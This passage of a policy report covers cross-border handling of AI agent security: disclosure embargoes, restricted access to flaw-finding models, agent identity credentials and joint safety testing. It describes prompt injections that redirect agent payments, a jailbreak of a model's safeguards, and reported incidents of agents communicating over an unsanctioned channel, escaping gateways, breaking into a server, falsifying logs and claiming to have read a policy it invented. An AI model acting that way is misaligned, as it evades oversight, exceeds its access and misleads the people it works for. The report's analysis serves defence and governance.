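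The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the team that first receives a report delay sharing it with other countries if spreading it would do more harm than good and limits on further sharing would not be enough. One of four other conditions must also apply: the maker expects a fix or user guidance within 72 hours, the report would be enough to build an attack, the team can share enough for others to protect themselves without the full text, or the team is already acting as go-between in a coordinated disclosure.

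These conditions suit the connector quite well, because its maintainer can stop documents from changing its settings. They fit a pure prompt injection less well. The attack is ordinary text, so almost any full report would contain enough to build one, and a team could nearly always justify a delay. That delay would last until an effective measure, such as an update or user guidance, is available. Advice to disconnect the tool might qualify, but if it didn't, the embargo might have no natural end.

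### When the maintainer finds the flaw first

If the Seattle company discovered the flaw itself, it would have to decide whether to warn the Hangzhou company before releasing a patch. A warning would help Chinese customers, but the Hangzhou company would then have two days to report the flaw to the ministry. The Atlantic Council has found that the Chinese government passes such reports to state-sponsored hackers, according to The World (2024).

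Microsoft gives security companies around the world early details of flaws in its products so that they can block attacks. Between June 24 and July 7, 2025, it notified these companies, including Chinese ones, three times about a flaw in its SharePoint software. Attacks using the flaw began on July 7, and Chinese hackers broke into at least half a dozen US government agencies, according to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak, since a researcher had already demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May.

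After an investigation, Microsoft cut back early access to notifications about security flaws for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, as Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reported. Microsoft says these companies now get general information six hours before the monthly patches and no sample attack code. Experienced partners without such a duty get guidance five days ahead. The rule depends on a company's legal obligations rather than its nationality, though it mainly affects Chinese firms. The affected companies' customers have less time to prepare as a result.

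### Who gets the models that find flaws

A model that finds software flaws can help attackers with thousands of kinds of break-in, while a report about one flaw helps with only one, and the model can help defenders on the same scale. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software by about the start of June 2026. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access so that they can find and repair flaws in their own systems. OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Both companies check users' identities, monitor what they do and can withdraw access, but each chooses its own criteria, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out.

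Organizations outside these schemes still benefit from them. When Mythos finds a flaw in a common operating system and the maker patches it, a bank in Frankfurt gets the patch too. But no outsider will examine the bank's own software, and its staff can't use Mythos to test it without access to the model. European finance ministers and the European Central Bank pressed for access for reasons like this, and around June 1 Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access.

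On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Mythos 5, for a small group of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, for general sale. On June 12, the US government directed the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

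The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had gotten the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, the suspension took very little away from attackers. The government also had no agreed scale for jailbreaks to help it decide whether this one justified such a drastic step.

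Anthropic blocked the technique with an additional filter, and the government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Some American organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

Defenders abroad did worse than those in the United States. ENISA lost its promised access before it could start. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to an earlier preview of Mythos throughout. It was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep access. ENISA only began testing Mythos 5 around September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that neither ENISA nor Britain's AI institute got the newer version, 5.1. The directive doesn't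 explain all of ENISA's delay, because Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating the terms of access.

Published accounts describe no attack that succeeded because of the suspension, so the harm is hard to measure, but the damage to trust is easier to see. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries had signed an open letter against the restrictions. A foreign power company that had built its security checks around Fable 5 would have learned that it needed a second supplier, possibly a Chinese one. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA has also obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra.

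The US Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A withdrawal could affect agents as well as people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to stop their agents and internal tools from sending requests to a restricted model on behalf of foreign staff.

### A shared channel for agent flaws

The OECD.AI article suggests building better channels for sharing AI vulnerabilities through the G7 and the OECD. A useful channel would let a researcher who finds a prompt injection hidden in a calendar invitation file a single report. Its staff would test the injection on the main models and connectors and warn every affected developer at the same time. The public record would list mitigations and the date each was last tested, because marking a prompt injection "fixed" would usually be wrong.

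Governments could start by connecting the systems they already have. ENISA's platform is meant to accept voluntary reports from anyone, including reports of near misses, and it could exchange cases with the new American clearinghouse. Including China would be harder, because Chinese researchers are allowed to report a flaw to the foreign developer of the product, but apparently not to a shared channel run by foreign governments. Either China would have to add the channel to its exceptions, or developers would have to pass the reports on themselves.

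The channel would need its own embargo rules. As with incident notices, full details should go first to those who can repair the flaw. Everyone else would get defensive advice, such as turning off a tool or requiring approval for certain actions. The embargo could end when a fix is ready, and after 90 days at the latest, unless the participants agree that publication would still do more harm than good. For a prompt injection, they could publish the defensive advice immediately and withhold the exact wording of the prompt for longer.

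This sharing could also help attackers, as Microsoft's experience suggests. The risk is greater for agent flaws than for ordinary ones, because an attack without a complete patch stays useful for longer. Each additional recipient also gives the details another place to leak from. The EU's rules on delaying reports allow a team to withhold them from another country's team if hackers have broken into the receiving team's systems.

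Governments could promise to keep these reports away from their own hackers, but nobody could check whether they kept that promise. This applies to the United States as well as China. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Limiting what the reports contain is safer than relying on such promises.

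Secrecy also does harm, some of it to the country that imposes it. Microsoft's customers needed the flaw reports that the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 sent to Microsoft, but after the United States put Qihoo 360 on a trade blacklist in June 2020, the number of flaws it was credited with reporting fell to almost nothing. The Atlantic Council considers the blacklisting the most convincing explanation, though some of the reports may have continued without credit. It found little sign that China's 2021 rules had reduced reports to most of the other American companies and projects it studied.

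### Rules for access

An agreement among allies could name the organizations that may use restricted models for defense, such as national cybersecurity agencies, power grid operators and large banks. Each organization would accept monitoring, protect its accounts and report misuse. Approving these organizations and their staff in advance, regardless of the staff's nationality, would avoid the problem Anthropic had in June. A government that wanted to cut off access would have to explain its reasons to the other members and, except in an emergency, give them some notice. In an emergency, it could suspend the users or functions that caused the concern and leave the rest running.

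Such an agreement would let the United States keep its power to cut off anyone's access, which it is unlikely to give up. The United States would follow a more predictable procedure in return for cooperation from countries whose companies are essential to the chip supply chain. Several groups are working toward something like this. G7 members discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, and the European Commission is preparing a blueprint for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The German Marshall Fund article proposes a transatlantic working group, partly because the existing export control bodies decide by consensus and update their lists slowly.

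Countries outside the alliance would not get the models, but they could get much of the benefit. Glasswing partners could examine widely used open-source components and send fixes to the maintainers, whose patches anyone can install. When an agent flaw has no patch, the shared channel could release defensive advice to all countries at the same time. Hospitals in Hangzhou and Lyon would then be told simultaneously to disconnect a faulty connector, and neither would receive the text of the attack.

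## Identifying agents across jurisdictions

A hospital that learns of a faulty connector may want to block every agent that uses it, but it usually can't tell which programs logging in to its systems are agents, or who runs them. Hugging Face had the same difficulty with its intruder in July. Agent identity is a verifiable record of which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions. Most of the necessary technology exists, but countries have not agreed whose records to accept or which agents should have to carry them.

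### Identity, authority and trust

People often use the word "identity" for four different things. Authentication means checking that a request comes from a particular agent. Representation concerns the person or company the agent acts for. Authorization limits what the agent may do, for example by setting a maximum payment. Trustworthiness is a judgment about how the agent will probably behave. A bank could authenticate an agent without knowing whether the owner had authorized the agent to move money. An agent with valid credentials can also be manipulated by a prompt injection.

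According to Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank told a webinar on November 11 that national systems are strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but only partly able to establish whom an agent acts for. Proof that somebody may represent a company is weak and often rests on administrative records alone. Governments have not yet built a way to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority.

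No one can certify an agent as permanently trustworthy, because an agent that passed its tests in March may be running on a new model by April, or an attacker may have planted false notes in its memory. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, is working on standards for agent identity. Under its plans, services would have to keep re-evaluating whether to trust an agent.

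### A hotel deposit, step by step

Suppose the Brazilian travel agency from the earlier hypothetical case is now doing honest business, and wants its agent to book 20 rooms with the Japanese hotel group and pay a non-refundable deposit of ¥900,000. The agency's payment company, which runs its own agent, will send the money. The hotel group wants proof that the agency approved the booking and the payment, because otherwise the agency might disown the booking and try to get the deposit back.

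The agency first has to show that it exists and that its finance manager is authorized to act for it. Brazil's company registers hold some of this information, but a booking system in Japan can't easily read it. One possible solution is the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, a digitally signed version of the 20-character code that banks already use to identify companies. An international foundation, GLEIF, oversees the organizations that issue it. A related credential can confirm a person's role in the company.

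The agency then gives the agent its own credential. The agency's identity system creates a matching private and public key, and signs a certificate that ties the public key to this agent and expires that evening. The agent's harness signs requests with the private key, and the hotel group checks the signatures with the public key. The hotel group now knows which agent it is dealing with, but not what the agent is allowed to do.

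For that, the finance manager signs in and approves a grant of authority. Eichholtzer listed what every such grant should record:

| What the grant records | In this case |
| --- | --- |
| Principal (the party the agent acts for) | The travel agency |
| Grantor | The finance manager |
| Actor | The booking agent |
| Permitted acts and their limits | Book 20 rooms with the hotel group; pay up to ¥1 million to the group's registered account |
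| Individual or joint action | The agent may act alone |
| Validity and status | Until Friday at 6 p.m., with an address where services can check for cancellation |
| Further delegation | Once, to the payment company's agent, for the deposit only |

When the deposit is due, the booking agent asks the agency's authorization server (the system that issues permissions) for a token, a short piece of data that gives the payment company's agent limited access. The booking agent should not share its own key, because then nobody could tell the two agents apart. The token allows one payment of ¥900,000 to the hotel group's account within the next hour. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's basic technical standards, published a format for such handovers in 2020, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The token names the agency as the principal and the payment company's agent as the current actor, and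 it can list the booking agent as an earlier actor. But under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow an action. The hotel group therefore has to trust that the agency's server checked the handover properly.

Eichholtzer explained several ways for a service to check a grant. The hotel group could keep its own record of what the agency's agents may do, which is practical for a regular customer. It could check with an authoritative source in Brazil at the time of the booking, much as Finnish online services use Suomi.fi e-Authorizations to check whether someone may act for another person or organization. Or it could accept a verifiable credential, a signed file that the agent brings along, which Eichholtzer compared to a sealed letter of authority. The credential probably suits a cross-border booking best, because the hotel group doesn't need a live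 connection to a Brazilian system. The hotel group's software checks the issuer's signature, has the agent sign a fresh random number to prove it holds the right key, and compares the payment with the limits.

The hotel group still has to decide whether to trust the Brazilian issuer, and it needs to know whether the agent's booking legally binds the agency. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, which connects systems, from regulatory interoperability, which makes countries' rules consistent. A common credential format would let the two companies' computers communicate, but Japanese and Brazilian courts could still disagree about who is bound by the contract. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting, which has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

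If the finance manager cancels the grant at 10:05 on Wednesday, the agency's server marks it as withdrawn. A hotel group that queries the server before each transaction will find out at once, but one that relies on the sealed letter alone may go on accepting the grant until Friday. The payment token lasts only an hour to limit this problem. The agency could also use the Shared Signals specifications to warn every service that has signed up for alerts. The OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that writes login standards, completed them in 2025. Canceling a grant doesn't recover money that the agent has already sent.

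### Theft, injection and anonymity

A thief who copies an ordinary payment token from a log file can use it. A newer type works only with the agent's private key, so a copy alone is useless. A thief who controls the payment company's server can probably use the key too, but the token still allows only a payment to the hotel group, so the thief would gain little. The damage would be far worse if the agent had been using the finance manager's own password. This is why Eichholtzer wants agents to have their own time-limited credentials and never use a citizen's login. Even an hour may be too long for a credential to last, because thieves can use stolen credentials within minutes.

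Prompt injection is harder to stop because the agent's credentials are genuine. A scammer might email the booking agent in the hotel group's name, with hidden text giving a new account for deposits. The agent would request a token to pay that account, but the agency's server would refuse because the grant covers only the registered one. If the finance manager had instead approved "hotel payments up to ¥1 million", the server would issue the token and the scammer would receive the money, even with strong authentication.

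Narrow permissions take more work to grant, and a busy manager may approve whatever appears on the screen. Eichholtzer recommended plain consent screens and human confirmation for high-risk actions. Even with these safeguards, hidden text could get the agent to book 20 non-refundable rooms for the wrong week without exceeding its permissions, and neither the server nor the hotel group would detect anything unusual.

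Somebody also has to monitor what agents do after they log in, because even a perfect credential for each agent would not reveal what a group of them is doing. Eichholtzer's colleague William Zhang compared a multi-agent system to a party for teenagers, where the host checks who they are at the door and then has to keep an eye on them. Biometric Update, citing an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reported that in July roughly 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board.

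An agent with no identifier can't complete the hotel booking if the hotel group requires one. But it could get into the reservation system through a software flaw, as OpenAI's agent did at the Medicare statistics site, or use an ordinary web browser and pass for a person. Identity checks work when an agent has to ask a service for something, but they do little to protect a server with an unpatched flaw.

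Identifiers could still help a victim after a break-in. If OpenAI had attached a signed company label to all traffic leaving its test systems, Hugging Face might have found the developer's name in its own logs. The label would have to come from a gateway that the agents couldn't control, because agents that falsify logs could presumably remove a label too. Even a gateway label might have failed in July, because the escaping agents might have avoided the gateway. But adding one would take little effort, and an IETF working group has been working since 2025 on a suitable tool, signatures that let websites verify which bot is visiting.

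### Who is writing the standards

The ITU launched its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI on July 9, 2026, with the backing of 54 governments. According to Biometric Update, it drew more than 400 participants, including 48 companies. The group's terms of reference list possible work on an identity design for agents, proof of delegation, payments, revocation, and trust between countries. They exclude the protocols that agents use, national digital IDs, and AI governance, so the group can describe a good credential but can't decide which agents must have one.

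The group scheduled its first in-person meeting for November 30 and December 1 at UNESCO in Paris. ITU does not appear to have published any results by early December. Further meetings will follow in Geneva in January 2027 and in Dubai in May. The group has general political support, since the 179 states at ITU's main conference in November agreed to promote secure and interoperable AI (IT-Online, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, 2026). But the group's specifications become international standards only if another body adopts them, normally ITU-T Study Group 17, which writes ITU's security standards.

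ITU-T Study Group 17 already maintains X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use. Its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists 25 projects on agents, 17 of which began in June. One would define a common data model for an agent's identity, so that systems in different countries store the same facts in the same way. Another would tie an agent's identity to its operator's declared purpose. A third concerns security flaws in OpenClaw, an assistant that broke into a gym's booking system. None of the 25 won final approval at the June meeting. The closest, a general text on security requirements for AI systems, moved on to consultation with governments and seems unlikely to be approved before the group's January meeting.

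The US standards institute, NIST, has started with companies' internal systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper for a project that would use commercially available technology. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST wants to demonstrate how existing identity practices can work for agents in businesses, then publish a practical guide. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Starting inside companies is sensible because one company can set the rules for all its own agents. But the project doesn't address the hardest part of the hotel booking, which is whether a company in Japan should accept a credential from Brazil.

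The most usable standards come from the IETF and the OpenID Foundation, although neither body designed them for AI agents. Besides token exchange, the IETF has standards for canceling tokens, for binding them to a key, and, since 2023, for setting detailed permissions, which can limit a token to a single payment of a stated amount to a stated account. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and many people have submitted drafts about agents, but a draft has no formal standing until the IETF takes it up. The OpenID Foundation's FAPI 2.0 profile combines several of these standards into a stricter package for banks and other services that need strong security. In June, Study Group 17 moved two FAPI 2.0 texts toward becoming ITU standards, according to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026).

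| Body | What it has published that bears on agent identity | Must anyone use it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ITU focus group | Terms of reference, but apparently no specifications yet | No |
| Study Group 17 | X.509 and other general standards; no approved text on agents as of June | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| NIST | Draft concept paper | No |
| IETF | General standards for tokens, delegation and signed web requests | Only if a law or contract requires it |
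| OpenID Foundation | Standards for login, high-security access and shared warnings | Only if a law or contract requires it; Brazil requires banks to use a version of FAPI for sharing customer data |

These bodies could easily duplicate one another's work. Study Group 17 asked the IETF to list the overlaps between their projects by August 31 and to consider one of the group's drafts as a starting point for a common design. In July it also invited the OpenID Foundation to join the focus group, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026). The situation is partly political, because governments have the final say at ITU, while engineers, many from large technology companies, run the IETF. The United States has long preferred to leave internet standards to groups like the IETF. NIST's program on agents, announced in February,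 aims for industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, according to IDMWORKS, an identity company.

The IETF and the OpenID Foundation should probably define how credentials work, since companies already use their software, while ITU helps governments recognize each other's issuers. ITU has 194 member states, including the United States, China, and many of the poorer countries that will use agents without building them. Biometric Update reports that 29 of the 42 national delegations at Study Group 17's June meeting came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. The Next Web (2026) warned that a focus group is slow and that companies will have set their own standards by the time it recommends anything. This criticism is fair, but it applies less to a list of recognized issuers, which only governments can draw up.

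### The case for a common scheme

The main argument for a common scheme is that separate ones are hard to connect. If 100 countries each developed their own format, linking every pair would take up to 4,950 arrangements. With a common format, each country would adapt its system only once, although it would still choose which foreign issuers to trust.

Digital identity for people shows how hard fragmentation is to repair later. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs the focus group, said it wants to avoid the same problem for agents. Biometric Update's *Building resilience into digital identity takes on new urgency* reports that even within the EU, the features of the new digital identity wallets still differed between countries about a month before they were due, and none of the wallets had official certification. Identity systems for agents are already fragmenting too. Biometric Update's *Agentic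 authorization emerges as biometrics’ next killer use case* describes a crowded market of competing products that link an agent to the person who authorized it, often by scanning the person's face or another part of the body.

Those products also illustrate the privacy objection. An agent might read the news for someone, ask about a medical symptom and book a hotel in one morning. If it presented the same identifier each time, the services could combine their records into a detailed profile of that person. Real-time checks would give the issuer a list of every service the agent visited, which a government could demand. Biometric data adds another risk because people can't change their faces after a leak. LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana* reports that data protection authorities from around the world met in Brussels in November and adopted a resolution on agents.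 It says the resolution emphasizes that existing privacy duties apply to agents and that human oversight matters.

Good design can prevent much of the tracking that agent identifiers make possible. An agent can use a different identifier with each service, so that services can't easily match their records. A verifiable credential can reveal only the facts a service needs, such as that the agent may spend ¥900,000. The service can check a published list of cancelled credentials without revealing to the issuer which agent it is checking. The issuer would still know who is behind each identifier and would disclose it only under a court order, which protects people less well in countries where courts grant such orders freely. The safest rule is to require identifiers only for payments, contracts and access to private accounts, and not for reading public web pages.

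Small developers might suffer if services accepted only agents from approved companies. The World Bank has advised services to keep a register of trusted agents, and a student who writes an open-source assistant may not be able to afford an audit to get onto one. Website certificates once cost money, but the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing them for free in 2015. The scheme could likewise offer free basic credentials that prove only who operates an agent, and require audits only for agents that handle large sums or sensitive systems. ITU says small developers can join the focus group for free if their country is an ITU member, but they are less likely than Thales or Huawei to have staff with time for meetings in Paris, Geneva and Dubai.

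The hardest dispute will probably be over the root of trust, the issuer at the top of the chain whose signature everyone accepts without further proof. Whoever controls it can create false identities or cancel real ones. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and somebody used a false Google certificate to spy on users in Iran. Governments can also interfere. A US directive cut off Anthropic's newest models in June, and a country that depended on an American root would worry about a similar cutoff. After Western companies stopped issuing certificates to many Russian websites in 2022, Russia set up its own issuer, but the main Western browsers don't accept its certificates.

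Electronic passports offer a better model than a single root. Each country signs its own passports, and ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, helps countries exchange the public keys used to check them. ICAO issues no passports, and a country that distrusts another's passports can refuse them. An agreement on agents could work the same way, with each government naming the issuers it vouches for and ITU or another body publishing the list. Some developers would rather avoid central issuers. Identity Week's *ToIP and DIF launch new working groups focused on trusted AI agents* reports that two groups are working on how people can safely delegate authority to agents using decentralized identity systems. Such systems remove the single point of control, but the hotel group would still have to decide whose signatures to trust.

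Criminals can evade any such scheme by running agents without identifiers, stealing credentials or registering a shell company. The scheme would help more with accidents. These caused the best-known incidents of 2026, and the large companies involved could have labeled their agents. The scheme would also let a bank or a hotel refuse unidentified agents for risky transactions without shutting out all automated customers. To make shell companies less useful, governments could remove an issuer from the list if it repeatedly vouched for them, much as browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar. Governments would have to give the issuer's honest customers time to switch to another issuer, because those customers' agents would stop working too.

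## Joint testing and mutual recognition of results

The Japanese hotel group can learn from a valid credential whom a booking agent works for, but not whether hidden text in an email could get the agent to book rooms for the wrong week. Finding that out requires attacking the agent in a test. If a laboratory in Brazil has already done this, Japan could accept the Brazilian result instead of repeating the test. Government institutes have run joint tests since 2024, partly to learn how closely their results agree. For agents, the results still differ too much for one country to rely on another's passing result, though some parts of an agent would be easier to certify than the whole.

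### What an agent security test consists of

To test the booking agent, a laboratory gives it a task, such as booking 20 rooms for the second week of May. The agent works in a simulated environment with a mailbox, a reservation system and a bank account that holds no real money. It has tools for searching for rooms, sending email and making payments. The attack might be an email with a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The laboratory also needs a scoring rule, such as passing the agent if it books the right rooms and ignores the hidden instruction.

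Each of these choices can change the result. An agent may ignore a clumsy attack but fall for a better one. It may behave unusually well if an address like bob@example.com reveals that the mailbox is fake. If the payment tool crashes and no money moves, the laboratory has to decide whether that counts as a pass. Scores also depend on the grader. People read an agent's steps carefully but slowly, so testers often use a second language model, known as a judge, to grade them.

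Even much simpler tests can give different results. In late 2024, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore each gave Llama 3.1 405B the same school math problems. The model scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 in the British one and 89.9 in Singapore's, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The three teams compared their code and found that they had used different methods to extract answers from the model's text and different limits on its length. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. On a reading test for which each team wrote its own instructions, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

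Neither test involved tools or an attacker. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, described the situation as "a mess" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), saying that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds more sources of variation.

### The Network's third exercise

The institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its third joint testing exercise was the first about agents, and every member except the United States took part. The Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes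 to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the exercise on data leakage and fraud, which Singapore led. The institutes collected 156 tasks in English, mostly from public test sets, and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, for a total of about 1,400 tasks. Each language had 132 simulated tools. The institutes tested two unnamed models as agents. Model A was larger and available only through its developer, while Model B was smaller and free to download.

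The tasks came in three types. Some users asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. Others made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained an injected instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The third type was harmless but easy to do carelessly, such as when a user asked the agent to post tweets from a file and one of them contained a password.

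Human graders passed Model A on about 46 percent of tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent depending on the language. Model B averaged 23 percent, ranging from 14 to 35 percent. When the two models' results were combined, the pass rate was slightly higher in English, at around 40 percent, but Model B's results alone did not show this pattern.

These figures are easy to misread. On the careless-handling tasks, an agent also failed if it couldn't operate its tools, so a low pass rate partly reflects poor tool use. Even among the harmless tasks in English, about 30 percent failed in execution. The institutes ran each task only once per model and language, and a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One invented personal data for a US Social Security application and said that the exercise used a fictional character.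 Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to the agents now on sale.

The finding about judges probably matters more for certification. Two other models graded the same work and disagreed with the human graders 23 and 28 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 15 percent in one language to 41 percent in another, and was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The model judges were usually more lenient than the human graders. For example, they classified a request for the agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. But in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter, so testers can't correct the problem by making every judge tougher. The human graders also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

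Britain led the other part of the exercise, on cybersecurity, which measured how well agents could hack. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. Two downloadable models, E and F, tried to solve puzzles from hacking competitions, where players search for a hidden string of text. The puzzles came from Cybench, a set of 40 at professional level, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. In one group of runs, Model E solved 67.5 percent of Intercode and 10.5 percent of Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5 percent of Intercode and 8.2 percent of Cybench.

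The institutes then changed one setting at a time, and most changes had little effect. Extra instructions to reason step by step didn't help. When the testers removed a tool, the agents usually ran the same commands through another one. Doubling the amount of text each agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. The main exception was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39 percent between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F's hardly changed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* attributes this drop to Model F, but the labels appear to be mixed up.

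Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40 percent of Model F's failures on Intercode and 13 percent of Model E's. One puzzle required a file from the internet that the environment couldn't reach, and both agents failed all ten of their attempts. Another gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. An institute that noticed the error would have reported a better score for the same agent.

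Chance also affected the results. Each agent tried every puzzle ten times, and on about half the Intercode puzzles it had both successes and failures, so a single attempt at one of those puzzles is nearly useless for certification.

### The same scenarios in Korea and Singapore

A smaller exercise between South Korea and Singapore gives the best evidence on whether two institutes would reach the same verdict on an agent. They tested how agents handle sensitive data in routine office work, such as paying refunds or setting up accounts for new employees, with no attacker involved. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models, for a total of 660 runs across both institutes. Each scenario had 5 to 15 specific conditions, such as no email disclosing a software key.

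Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | Tested in | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that met every safety condition | Singapore | 57% | 36% | 14% |
| | South Korea | 35% | 14% | 3% |
| Runs that were fully safe and also did the task correctly | Singapore | 39% | 14% | 2% |
| | South Korea | 8% | 3% | 0% |
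| Safety conditions that never came into play | Singapore | 4.5% | 12% | 26% |
| | South Korea | 16% | 18% | 82% |

The institutes ranked the models in the same order but gave them very different scores. If a law required an agent to be fully safe in at least half of its runs, Model A would pass in Singapore and fail in South Korea. Singapore AISI attributes the gap to differences in the setup and in the software around the models.

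The last two rows show another problem, which is that an agent can't leak anything in an email it never manages to send. In South Korea, Model C failed so early in most tasks that 82 percent of its safety conditions never applied. It met 28 of the remaining 47, so its pass rate of about 60 percent is based on few conditions.

People checked a tenth of the runs. In both countries, they disagreed with the automated judge on 18 percent of safety conditions and 6 or 7 percent of correctness conditions. Disagreement was lower than in the third exercise, perhaps because the judge had to answer narrow factual questions. The people who read the logs also found failures that would not show up in a pass rate. One agent couldn't open the company's data-sharing policy but claimed to have read it, then made up a policy and followed that.

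So the institutes can probably agree that one agent handles data better than another, but not yet on whether either is good enough to certify. The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to support certification, and buyers couldn't have used the results because the models were anonymous. The exercises also didn't test for the behavior behind the worst incidents of 2026. The injection tasks show whether an agent gives in to manipulation, and the hacking puzzles show whether it can break into systems when told to. A separate test is needed to show whether an agent will break into a stranger's server unprompted to finish an ordinary task.

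### The United States, China and the next steps

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise by early December 2026. In February its members agreed that testers should examine whole AI systems as well as models, but had not settled how, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. It recommends that testers always use the same scoring criteria when they compare models, but lets them adapt their instructions to each model to find out the most it can do. It does not cover tests of agents, attacks on safeguards or the interpretation of results. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open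 questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The United States founded the Network, helped lead the 2024 exercise and hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It did not take part in the third exercise, though the testers used an American version of Cybench. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it among the participants in the second exercise, which covered safety in different languages. The American center's stated aims in the Network include countering authoritarian influence, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

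The United States now does much of its testing work domestically. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes a classified benchmarking process that began in June. Another government can hardly recognize results it isn't allowed to see, though secrecy makes sense for tests of hacking ability.

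China has its own institute but is not a member of the Network. The planned US-China dialogue should include an exchange of testing practices, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but the rules give outside evaluators no right to continuing access during development, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Foreign laboratories can get around this by downloading the many Chinese models that are publicly available, but they can't download a finished agent that runs on a Chinese company's servers.

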